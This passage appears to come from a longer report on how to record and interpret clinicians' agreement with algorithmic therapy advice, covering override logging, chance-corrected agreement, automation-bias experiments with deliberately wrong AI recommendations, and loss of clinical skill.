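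Storing a clinician's "unsure" as agreement raises the agreement rate and hides the cases most worth reviewing. Storing it as no response is also misleading, because the hospital might make its alerts louder even though the clinician had read the advice and was hesitating over it.

In the Ho Chi Minh City pilot, a model analysed the pulse signal from a wearable sensor and sent an alert when it put the probability of severe tetanus above 50 percent. A study doctor who was not treating the patients assessed the alerts. Noori and colleagues examined one patient who progressed to the most severe grade. The doctor confirmed eight alerts as showing severe disease. Another five came in the six hours before the ward staff recognized the severe disease, but the doctor had dismissed them or marked them as uncertain. The ward staff didn't know about the alerts, so the alerts can't have influenced when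 they diagnosed it.

Noori and colleagues count the dismissed and uncertain alerts together, so it isn't clear how many of the five the doctor had rejected. The difference matters because an unsure doctor might have looked again an hour later if the software had prompted it. There were also 20 false alarms for this patient, so doubt was reasonable.

The same pilot classified alerts as "handled" if a clinician interacted with them and "ignored" if not. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients. Noori and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been tired of alerts, unsure what the alerts meant, or already aware that the patient was very ill. The pilot would classify an alert as "ignored" in any of these cases, even if the clinician agreed with it and didn't need it.

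Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014), in *Glucose control in intensive care*, tested Space GlucoseControl, an intensive care system from the German company B. Braun, in 40 patients in Graz and Zurich. A nurse enters a glucose reading, and the system recommends an insulin rate and a time for the next reading. Once the nurse confirms the rate, the system sets the pump.

One patient had a glucose level of 6.5 millimoles per litre. The system advised continuing the same insulin rate and measuring again in four hours. The nurse felt uneasy and measured after 90 minutes. Glucose had fallen to 4.5, but the nurse did not enter the reading and the insulin continued. At four hours it was 2.1, which is dangerously low. Amrein and colleagues think the algorithm would almost certainly have advised stopping the insulin if the nurse had entered the 4.5 reading.

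In the system's data, this case would look like an accepted recommendation, because the nurse hadn't rejected anything and the reading that caused the concern was missing. An "unsure" button that prompted a new measurement might have helped, although a nurse who doesn't enter a reading may not press the button either.

### The clinician's confidence and the algorithm's

The algorithm's confidence and the clinician's confidence need separate fields, because either can be high when the other is low. If the algorithm gives a 95 percent chance that a lower oxygen fraction will be safe and the nurse is unsure, the nurse may have noticed something that the sensors can't measure. If the algorithm gives only a 55 percent chance and the nurse accepts at once, the nurse may not have read the number.

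*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a study in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases and rated their confidence, first without help, then after seeing the algorithm's dose, and finally after seeing its explanation as well. Three specialists provided reference doses, so researchers can tell whether the advice brought the clinicians' doses closer to the reference or only made the clinicians more confident.

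The algorithm's stated confidence needs checking against what happened later. For evening appointments in New York, the model predicted that 31.7 percent of patients would not turn up, but the actual figure was 58.5 percent. These appointments were under a tenth of a percent of the total, so an overall average would have hidden the error. A ventilator log could be used for the same check. If staff applied the recommended setting in 200 cases where the algorithm gave an 80 percent chance that saturation would stay above 92 percent, saturation should have stayed above that level in about 160 of them.

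The model's confidence can also depend on signal quality. In the tetanus pilot, the model gave a probability of at least 90 percent for 39.8 percent of alerts at night and 14.6 percent during the day. Noori and colleagues suggest that nursing and other daytime care disturb the signal. The patients may have been just as ill during the day as at night, in which case a doctor who responded only to high-confidence alerts would tend to miss the daytime ones.

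Another approach is to run the model several times on the same input and compare its answers. The language model in San Diego read patients' notes to answer questions about their sepsis care, and its repeated answers matched 95.4 percent of the time on average. They matched 86.4 percent of the time on whether the patient had an infection, a question that required interpretation. This method measures only consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

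### Reasons for an override

Nurses in the Space GlucoseControl study overruled 59 of 3,285 insulin recommendations, or 1.8 percent. They chose less insulin 54 times and more 5 times. The differences ranged from 0.1 to 18 units an hour. Some nurses gave no insulin when the system recommended 0.6 units an hour, while others gave 5 units an hour instead of 15. Apart from the size of the recommended change, the main reason was that the nurse felt uneasy about the rate.

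Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart*, found the same tendency on an ordinary ward when they tested GlucoTab, a program that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Physicians followed 94.2 percent of its recommendations for the total daily dose. Nurses accepted 99.5 percent of the long-acting insulin doses but only 85.0 percent of the fast-acting doses. When staff changed a fast-acting dose, they usually reduced it, typically by about 2 units.

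A single agreement rate for GlucoTab would hide this pattern. Fast-acting insulin can cause low glucose within hours, so it makes sense that nurses reduced those doses most often. Still, the study doesn't show that the reductions were right. It had 30 patients and no control group, took place on a specialist diabetes ward, and had two authors from the company that makes GlucoTab.

A log is more useful if it sorts reasons by what someone could do about them. The categories below come from cases in the trials and from the earlier ventilator example with weighted penalties.

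| Reason | Example | Possible follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement is unreliable | An irregular heart rhythm disturbs the readings of a fluid system | Improve fault detection |
| The algorithm lacks information | Beacon's model leaves out the oxygen that an ECMO machine adds | Add the information or suspend the advice |
| The clinician weighs the harms differently | Protecting the lungs matters more for this patient than blood acidity | Review the penalties |
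| The change is too large or too small | A nurse sets 5 units of insulin an hour instead of 15 | Review the limits and step size |
| The clinician feels uneasy | A nurse distrusts an insulin rate but can't say why | Measure again soon |

The last category is useful, though it may look unscientific, because without it a nurse would have to choose a false reason or accept the advice. A free-text box can record reasons the list leaves out. Researchers can sort the comments later, as Noori and colleagues did when they grouped doctors' comments on tetanus alerts into four categories.

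The form should also ask what the clinician would have done. In *Assessing physicians’ agreement and the completeness of the decision aid ‘arriba Diabetes’*, Lindner, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) asked German general practitioners (GPs) whether a program had recommended the right intensity of diabetes treatment. The GPs disagreed with the program in 19 of 152 consultations. In 13 of these, they gave an alternative, which was more intensive in 8 cases and less intensive in 5. Only 5 of the 13 alternatives would have changed the patient's treatment category. The GPs gave no alternative in the other 6 disagreements, so the size of those differences is unknown.

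If a form asks for details only after a rejection, accepting is the quickest way to finish, and this alone could raise the agreement rate. Also asking for a reason after a small random share of acceptances would reduce the difference in effort and might reveal why clinicians agree.

### What automatic systems can log

An insulin pump that recalculates every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, many of them while its user is asleep. If the user intervenes once, counting the other 287 as agreement would give an agreement rate of 99.7 percent. That rate would be meaningless because nobody considered most of those decisions.

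Researchers can count interventions such as manual doses, emergency stops, periods when someone switched off the automatic function, and changes to targets or limits. Each entry needs a time, the person responsible, and the values before and after. Rates should be per hour of automatic operation, since people have fewer chances to intervene when a pump runs for two hours than when it runs all day.

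A clinician's change to a device's limits may be the clearest sign of disagreement with its algorithm. If a therapist lowers a robot's maximum assistance after three sessions, the software can no longer give as much help, so the therapist has no further reason to override it. The number of overrides then falls, even though the therapist still disagrees with the algorithm.

Switch-offs can also distort the results. If nurses turn off automatic ventilation whenever a patient becomes unstable, the remaining hours will be the easy ones, and the system will seem to perform better than it does. The log should therefore keep recording the patient's measurements while the automatic function is off. It also has to show when only part of the function is off, for example when staff disable INTELLiVENT-ASV's oxygen control but not its carbon dioxide control.

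None of this gives an agreement rate comparable with that of an advisory system. A clinic could measure one by showing a therapist a random sample of past automatic changes each week, with the measurements available at the time, and asking for the same responses: agree, modify, reject or unsure. Ideally, the clinic would hide the results of each change, since a good result can make the therapist more likely to approve a poor decision.

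### Three agreement rates from one log

Suppose an advisory system makes 100 recommendations. Clinicians accept 70, modify 12, reject 8, mark 4 as unsure and leave 6 unanswered.

| What the researchers count | Calculation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of all recommendations | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |
| Accepted, out of those accepted or rejected | 70 ÷ 78 | 90% |
| Accepted or modified, leaving out unsure and unanswered | 82 ÷ 90 | 91% |

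All three calculations are correct. The 70 percent is the share of advice that clinicians accepted unchanged. The 90 percent leaves out 22 recommendations, including all those that clinicians thought needed adjusting. The 91 percent includes modifications as agreement, which is reasonable if the nurse chose 48 percent oxygen instead of 45. But it would also include cases where the nurse raised the oxygen to 55 percent when the advice was to lower it.

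The choice of denominator matters even more when something goes wrong. Suppose the alert sound stops working and 20 recommendations that clinicians would have accepted go unanswered. The share of all recommendations accepted falls from 70 to 50 percent. Of the recommendations that clinicians either accepted or rejected, the share accepted falls only from 90 to 86 percent (50 of 58), so a manager who watched that figure might not notice the fault.

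If the device acted unless someone objected, the six unanswered recommendations would take effect, and so would the four that clinicians were unsure about if they didn't object in time. The device would then apply 80 of the 100 recommendations unchanged, even though clinician agreement had not increased. Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by publishing all five counts.

### Agreement by chance

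Two raters will often agree by chance if both favour the same answer in nearly every case. Suppose a clinician and an algorithm each review 100 cases separately and choose between "change" and "no change". Each chooses "no change" 90 times, and they agree in 86 cases.

| | Clinician: no change | Clinician: change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: no change | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Algorithm: change | 7 | 3 | 10 |
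| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that compares this agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two chose at random in the same proportions, they would both choose "no change" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases and both choose "change" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 82 percent, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

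The table shows why the value is low. The algorithm recommended a change in only three of the ten cases where the clinician wanted one. An algorithm that never recommended a change would agree with this clinician in 90 cases, four more than the real one, but its kappa would be zero.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so the same 86 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.72 if both had chosen "change" half the time. Two hospitals with different patients can therefore get different kappas from equally good algorithms. Basic kappa also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether the algorithm's dose was slightly too low or ten times too high. For both reasons, readers need the full table as well as the kappa.

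### Repeated cases from a few people

The 87.5 percent figure for the Gesture Therapy planner comes from 63 of 72 cases. The usual formulas give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 78 to 93 percent, but they assume that the cases are independent, and these were not because they involved only three players and one physiotherapist. Sessions from the same player tend to resemble each other, so later sessions add less information than the first.

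A common correction estimates how many independent cases the data are worth:

effective number = number of cases ÷ (1 + (cases per person − 1) × similarity)

Similarity is 0 if a person's cases are no more alike than cases from different people, and 1 if they are identical. Suppose each player accounts for 24 of the 72 cases and the similarity is 0.1, an invented but modest value. The effective number of cases is then 72 ÷ 3.3, or about 22, and the interval for the same 87.5 percent runs from about 68 to 96 percent.

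Even this range is too narrow to describe how often physiotherapists in general would agree. Another physiotherapist might have agreed in 60 percent of cases or in nearly all of them, and no formula can estimate the variation between physiotherapists from one person's answers.

Noori and colleagues had many more people, so they could use a better method. Their 223,840 records from Bern came from only 212 patients. To calculate several of their confidence intervals, they drew 500 random samples of patients, keeping each patient's records together, and recalculated the result for each sample. The spread of the 500 results reflects how much patients differ. This method wouldn't make the Gesture Therapy figure reliable, because resampling three players can't show how other players would behave.

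In the study by Lindner and colleagues, GPs agreed with the program in 87 percent of consultations, with an interval of 80.4 to 91.8 percent. The interval treats the 152 consultations as independent, although they came from only 34 GPs. Most of the GPs used the program with just four patients, so correcting for this would probably change the interval only modestly. A larger concern is that the researchers recruited GPs through an association of doctors who already used other programs from the same family and may have been inclined to like this one.

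### When clinicians disagree with each other

An algorithm can't be expected to match clinicians more closely than they match one another. In Nimri, Oron and colleagues' (2022) comparison of insulin pump settings, the 17 physicians agreed with each other on the direction of a change 49.8 to 54.2 percent of the time, depending on the setting, and with the algorithm 47.6 to 55.3 percent.

Nimri, Tirosh and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Insulin Dose Adjustments Made by Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support Systems*, repeated the comparison with 20 physicians and 17 patients who injected their insulin. Again, the algorithm agreed with physicians on direction about as well as they agreed with each other, but it consistently recommended smaller changes than they did. If researchers count only direction, an algorithm that adds 2 percent to a dose agrees fully with a physician who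 adds 20 percent. Smaller changes may be safer, but a patient with high glucose could wait longer for a dose that works. Both studies were surveys, and no patient received the doses.

Researchers can measure the size of a disagreement over insulin dosing as the difference in units between doses. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, two endocrinologists chose hourly insulin doses for patients after heart surgery, and the average of their doses served as the reference. In the first set of patients, the algorithm's doses differed from the reference by 0.9 units on average, and the treating clinicians' doses differed by 1.97 units. In a second set, the average differences were 1.90 units for the algorithm and 2.24 units for the clinicians.

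The endocrinologists could see how each patient's glucose later changed, which the treating clinicians could not know when they chose the doses. The algorithm also had only the current data, so its result is still encouraging. But in an average distance, a dose 2 units too high counts the same as one 2 units too low, although the higher dose is more likely to cause an emergency.

In *Within- and between-therapist agreement on personalized parameters for robot-assisted gait therapy*, van Dellen, Aurich-Schuler and Labruyère (2023) tested how closely therapists agree on settings for the Lokomat, a robot that moves the legs on a treadmill while a harness carries part of the body's weight. Fourteen children and adolescents with walking disorders took part. Therapists were paired from a group of five, and the two in each pair separately chose settings for a moderate and a vigorous exercise. One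 of the two chose again three to seven days later, without seeing the earlier settings.

The therapists mostly agreed on walking speed, with a median difference of 0.2 kilometres an hour. Their choices of weight support were also usually close, although in one case they were 31 percentage points apart. They agreed much less on how strongly the robot should guide the legs. On a scale from 40 to 200 percent, the median difference between two therapists was 15 points for the moderate exercise and 20 for the vigorous one, and the largest difference was 60.

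For the vigorous exercise, a therapist's second choice also differed from the first by a median of 20 points, so therapists were typically as far from their own earlier setting as from a colleague's. Some of this difference may reflect changes in the children, such as being more tired on one of the days. But the same therapists chose speeds within about 0.1 kilometres an hour of their earlier ones, so changes in the children probably don't explain all of it.

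According to van Dellen and colleagues, therapists can immediately see the effect of a change in speed, whereas children respond to a change in guidance in different ways. The Lokomat's screen also doesn't show how much force the robot is applying. Therapists may have different aims, too. One might use strong guidance so that the child can push against it, and another might reduce it so that the child can explore new movements. If a developer trained software on these choices, a guidance setting that differed from a therapist's by 20 points would not necessarily be an error.

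All five therapists worked at one hospital and had similar training, so therapists elsewhere might agree even less. Before setting a target for agreement, a developer should measure how well the clinicians at that site agree with each other on each setting, because a target of 95 percent might be sensible for speed but impossible for guidance.

### Agreement, trust and benefit

A high agreement rate shows that clinicians found the recommendations acceptable under the conditions of the study, but not necessarily that they trusted the system. In the Space GlucoseControl study, nurses in Graz and Zurich overruled about the same small share of recommendations. Yet 21 of the 33 nurses who answered a questionnaire in Graz said they trusted the system completely, compared with 2 of 18 in Zurich. Amrein and colleagues attributed the difference to better training in Graz and familiarity with the maker's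 pumps.

Taking part in a study may have led some Zurich nurses to accept advice they didn't trust. Alternatively, the nurses who filled in the questionnaire may not have made most of the decisions, because a study nurse ran the system there during the day. A log of who responded to each recommendation could show which explanation is right.

A low agreement rate doesn't show that advice is dangerous. Researchers used data from 25 adults to test a program that gives weekly dose advice to people with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin. Its recommendations agreed with those of endocrinologists in 67.9 percent of comparisons. The endocrinologists also checked each of the program's recommendations for the risk of causing low glucose, and over 99 percent passed. The program and the endocrinologists disagreed outright in only 6.4 percent of comparisons. In another 16.7 percent, only one of them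 recommended a change, and the remaining 9.0 percent were not comparable.

The 67.9 percent also combines full agreement between the program and the endocrinologist (27.8 percent of comparisons) with partial agreement (40.1 percent). Among patients who mostly kept to their prescribed doses, full agreement was 50.8 percent, but the combined figure was almost the same (67.5 percent), so reporting only the combined figure would hide the difference in full agreement.

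The safety check can also miss advice that is too cautious to cause low glucose but leaves glucose too high. In a four-week pilot, 16 of the adults received the program's advice after a physician had reviewed it. Between the first week and the last, low-glucose events at night fell by 43 percent, but the share of the night that patients spent in the target range also fell, from 56.7 to 45.7 percent. The pilot was small and had no control group, so the program may not have caused either change. Whatever the cause, neither the agreement rate nor the safety review could have revealed the drop in time in range, so the record needs an outcome field.

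## Whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations

In that pilot, a physician checked the program's insulin advice before it reached patients. A check like this protects patients only if the reviewer can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Several research groups have tested whether clinicians can do this, often by deliberately including wrong advice.

### What it takes to notice an error

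Suppose a program recommends less oxygen because the pulse oximeter reads 97 percent, but the sensor has slipped and the true saturation is 89 percent. A nurse who looks only at the program's screen can't find the error, because the recommendation fits the reading. The nurse needs the skill to suspect the reading and the time to check it against information the program lacks, such as a new blood sample or the patient's appearance. The nurse also has to feel free to refuse the recommendation, which is harder if a senior colleague trusts the program or if the nurse might have to defend the refusal in court.

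In Gricourt and colleagues' study, the anaesthetists who refused one in five fluid doses had most of these advantages. They could see for themselves what was happening in the operating theatre, and their job was to judge each dose.

Reviewers can fail by following bad advice, rejecting good advice, or approving without looking. A doctor who studies a wrong dose and believes it is right gives the patient the same treatment as one who presses "accept" out of habit, but the first may need better information and the second fewer interruptions. Automation bias can cause both errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, which traced over-reliance to how people divide their attention.

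### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose an hourly dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that the researchers had made up but presented as an AI system's recommendations. For two of the six patients, these doses were unsafe, meaning far too high or far too low. The doctors could revise their own doses, then said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended ones.

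The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92 percent for unsafe recommendations, but this figure also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. In 40 percent of cases, doctors had wanted a senior opinion before seeing any recommendation, so some of those requests may have been unrelated to noticing a danger.

This is good evidence that review can work, although the conditions helped. The doctors had no time pressure, knew that the system had not yet been tested on current patients, and were asked after every recommendation whether they would stop it. On a real ward, a clinician may not respond at all to a device that acts unless they object.

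The wrong doses were also extreme. A device with well-chosen limits would block many such doses before a doctor saw them, so its reviewers would mostly see errors that look plausible. Festor and colleagues' figure of 83 percent is probably too high for those errors.

A doctor who rejects a recommendation may also still be influenced by it. After unsafe recommendations, the doctors changed their noradrenaline doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe ones. The unsafe recommendations were further from the doctors' initial doses, which left more room for change, but the doctors were still responding to bad advice.

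Unsafe recommendations should be much rarer in practice than in this experiment. If 20 in 1,000 were unsafe, and doctors refused the same shares of unsafe and safe recommendations as in the experiment, they would refuse about 17 unsafe ones and 284 safe ones. More than nine in ten refusals would be of safe recommendations. This may do little harm, since nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient with sepsis and the doctor's own choice may be as good. But a refusal would be only a weak sign that something had gone wrong with the algorithm.

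### Plausible errors in choosing antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested subtler mistakes. They asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. Each clinician answered 5 questions without advice and 12 with it, and 4 of the 12 recommendations were wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Venlafaxine is a common antidepressant, so a clinician would have to connect the drug with the patient's medical history to notice the mistake.

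Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. The table shows the clinicians' average scores.

| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, with an uninformative explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, with the patient features behind it | 0.262 |
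| Wrong recommendation, with relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Wrong advice significantly lowered clinicians' scores, but correct advice did not significantly raise them. Overall, clinicians scored 0.356 with advice and 0.357 without it, and they would have scored 0.667 if they had always chosen the recommended drug. They therefore lost far more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice.

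The clinicians had some reason to be wary, because the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so nobody could learn how reliable the advice was. Clinicians who reported more familiarity with machine learning scored slightly lower. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those with no familiarity. The researchers recruited people through social media over two days and paid them with a $20 gift card, so some may have answered carelessly.

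According to an article in Medical Economics, about 75 percent of studies on the subject have found that people distrust and override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate, and this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

### Improving on poor advice

A clinician can also use a poor recommendation as a starting point. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used advice from a real model, including the errors it made. In the records of 6,928 patients, the model's choices seemed better overall than the treating doctors', but the advantage disappeared in most kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician worked through four to six of them, with advice on all but one. A panel of five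 specialists had already rated every treatment option.

Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best options 56.3 percent of the time. Had they always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen one of the best options only 31.8 percent of the time. Physicians without advice did so 47.1 percent of the time, and the difference between the two groups of physicians was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports having a physician review the model's advice more strongly than it supports giving physicians the advice at all.

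The options formed a grid, with fluid on one axis and drugs that raise blood pressure on the other. Physicians often chose an option one step away from a poor recommendation, for example by accepting the fluid and changing the drug. Those who did were much more likely to choose one of the best options than those who moved further away. This result depends on where the best options lay in six cases, and might not hold in others. Physicians also chose the exact recommendation more often than they would have without advice, and this increase was no smaller when the advice was poor.

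A screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" would make this kind of correction more difficult. A therapist who agrees that a patient needs a harder exercise but thinks the robot's suggested increase is too large should be able to enter a smaller one.

Sivaraman and colleagues had expected physicians to think more independently if the advice told them less, so they gave some physicians two or three options to consider and others a list of options to avoid. Physicians chose the best option 47.9 percent of the time with options to consider and 42.9 percent with options to avoid. The 42.9 percent rate was significantly lower than the rate with a single recommendation. Some physicians found it frustrating to see conflicting options with similar confidence. A few who saw a single recommendation wrote that it made them think harder about the patient, and one said this was because it felt as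 if someone was "watching over me judging my decision."

### Wrong diagnoses from language models

Most recent experiments with deliberate errors concern diagnosis. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial in Pakistan in which physicians would diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult suggestions from the language model ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 physicians. Half received suggestions without errors, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

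Physicians offered the flawed suggestions scored 73.3 percent for their reasoning, while those offered sound ones scored 84.9 percent. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. If it came entirely from the three cases with flawed suggestions, the loss averaged about 28 points per case. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent consulted the model, although they didn't have to.

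The title attributes the loss to automation bias, but the trial can't show how much of the loss came from that bias because no group worked without ChatGPT. A physician who ignored a flawed suggestion would still have scored lower than one who had a correct suggestion to rely on. Jacobs and colleagues avoided this problem by including questions without advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions, many about diagnosis and some about treatment. After answering, the physicians saw the answer of a program called CORA, with its sources, and could change their own. CORA was wrong on about one question in eight. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

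Physicians who had been right kept their answer 65 percent of the time when CORA was wrong, and physicians who had been wrong switched to the right answer 64 percent of the time when CORA was right. Each kind of failure therefore occurred in just over a third of the relevant cases, even though the group benefited overall.

Errors can do less damage when they are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a diagnostic trial in which pathologists examined tissue with a model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of these, the researchers judged that a pathologist had given a worse diagnosis by adopting the model's error. Experiments in which a third or half of the advice is wrong may exaggerate the total harm, although they are the only practical way to collect enough errors to study.

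The exact percentages from diagnosis don't apply to therapy. A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, while a ventilator setting can be slightly too high, and the next reading may reveal the error. A number on a screen is also less persuasive than a fluent paragraph. But clinicians probably still find it hard to reject a wrong therapy recommendation that seems well supported. They may be even less likely to reject it if they have a few seconds for each setting, compared with more than ten minutes for each of Qazi and colleagues' cases.

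### Do explanations help?

The experiments give little support for the idea that explanations help clinicians catch wrong recommendations. An explanation could expose an error if, for example, a program recommended more insulin because of a glucose reading that the nurse knew to be false. Showing the reading would let the nurse refuse the recommendation.

In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation appeared with the patient features behind it. They scored significantly lower than they did without advice, but not clearly lower than they did with wrong advice and no explanation. The explanation didn't offset the wrong advice, but the experiment doesn't prove that it misled clinicians further. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a diagnostic study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations didn't undo the effect of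 biased advice.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors written sepsis cases and advice from a real model, with no deliberate errors. The advice shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour on its own and by almost the same amount, 85, when it came with an explanation listing the most influential measurements. Doctors who called the explanation useful didn't follow the explained advice any more closely.

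In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to observe more directly what 19 of the doctors from the simulated ward did with explanations. The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommended doses. The four kinds of explanation got only slightly more attention, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Festor and colleagues also found that doctors didn't look back at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more after unsafe advice. The doctors seem to have recognized a bad dose by comparing it with what they already had in mind, which works for an extreme dose but may fail for a wrong dose that looks plausible.

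Citations had a stronger effect in Chanda and colleagues' study. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously.

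### Other remedies

Asking clinicians to choose before they see the advice lets them compare it with their own decision. Festor and colleagues and Chanda and colleagues both did this, and clinicians still missed some errors. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show how many errors choosing first prevented. *AI Consilium* summarizes a diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues that tried both orders. Physicians did better with the model than with ordinary resources in either order, but neither order proved better than the model alone. Choosing first also takes time, so it is more realistic for a daily insulin dose than for a ventilator setting that may need adjusting several times an hour.

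The evidence for showing confidence ratings is stronger, though it comes only from diagnosis. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second trial by Qazi and colleagues, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions, three of which contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each suggestion, a traffic light with a confidence rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

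The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The rating also came from other models, so it was more like a second opinion than a program's estimate of its own confidence. A therapy device could use this approach only if the second algorithm used different information. If both algorithms used readings from the same slipped oximeter, both would probably give the wrong recommendation a green light.

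A colleague's second opinion can help a doctor catch an unsafe recommendation or lead the doctor to accept one. On the simulated ward, less experienced doctors asked for a senior opinion more often than experienced ones (70 against 28 percent), and requests were more common after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the senior doctor would usually reject an unsafe dose. They tested the effect of a colleague who was wrong by having the nurse follow a script and try up to three times to change the doctor's mind in one of the two unsafe cases. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a dose they had planned to stop.

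Reducing the number of prompts might do most to prevent approval by habit, but none of these experiments tested it. Clinicians don't form a habit over six patients with a researcher in the room, but nurses who get advice around the clock, as in the Beacon trials, might. A hospital could check for habitual approval by recording how long each recommendation was on the screen before someone accepted it. Nurses who accept most changes within a second can hardly have checked the patient, even if the agreement rate is high. With fewer prompts, though, the device would have to make some changes alone or leave them unmade.

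### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on a system for months may become worse at the task themselves, and then at judging the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

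A drop of 6 points would matter to patients, but the study was not randomized. The patients may have differed between the two periods, perhaps because doctors used the software for some kinds of patient more than others. The review also mentions seasonal variation and other changes over time. Each period lasted only three months, and the study covered only one country.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent afterwards, not a significant change. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, which was also not significant after adjustment. The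 inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. That would help little in a hospital that keeps its system running, because its clinicians would work without it only occasionally, much like the Polish doctors. The software also didn't improve detection for the experienced Norwegian doctors, who may never have relied on it much.

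The review's search found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study, which concerned spotting growths on a screen. Choosing an insulin dose or deciding how firmly a robot should guide a leg takes different skills, so the extent of skill loss in therapy is unknown. A clinic could start measuring it by hiding the system's advice for a small random share of decisions until the clinician has chosen a setting. This would also keep clinicians in practice. If their choices increasingly differed from those of colleagues who don't use the system, that would be an early warning of skill loss.

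## How automatic devices fail and hand control back

When an automatic device fails, the person who has to take over may not have chosen a dose by hand for months and, if they are at home, may be asleep. Many of the clearest public examples involve insulin delivery, because the FDA publishes notices when manufacturers recall or correct a device. In these cases, the error began in the sensor, software, pump, alarm or handover to a person.

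### A sensor that reads too low

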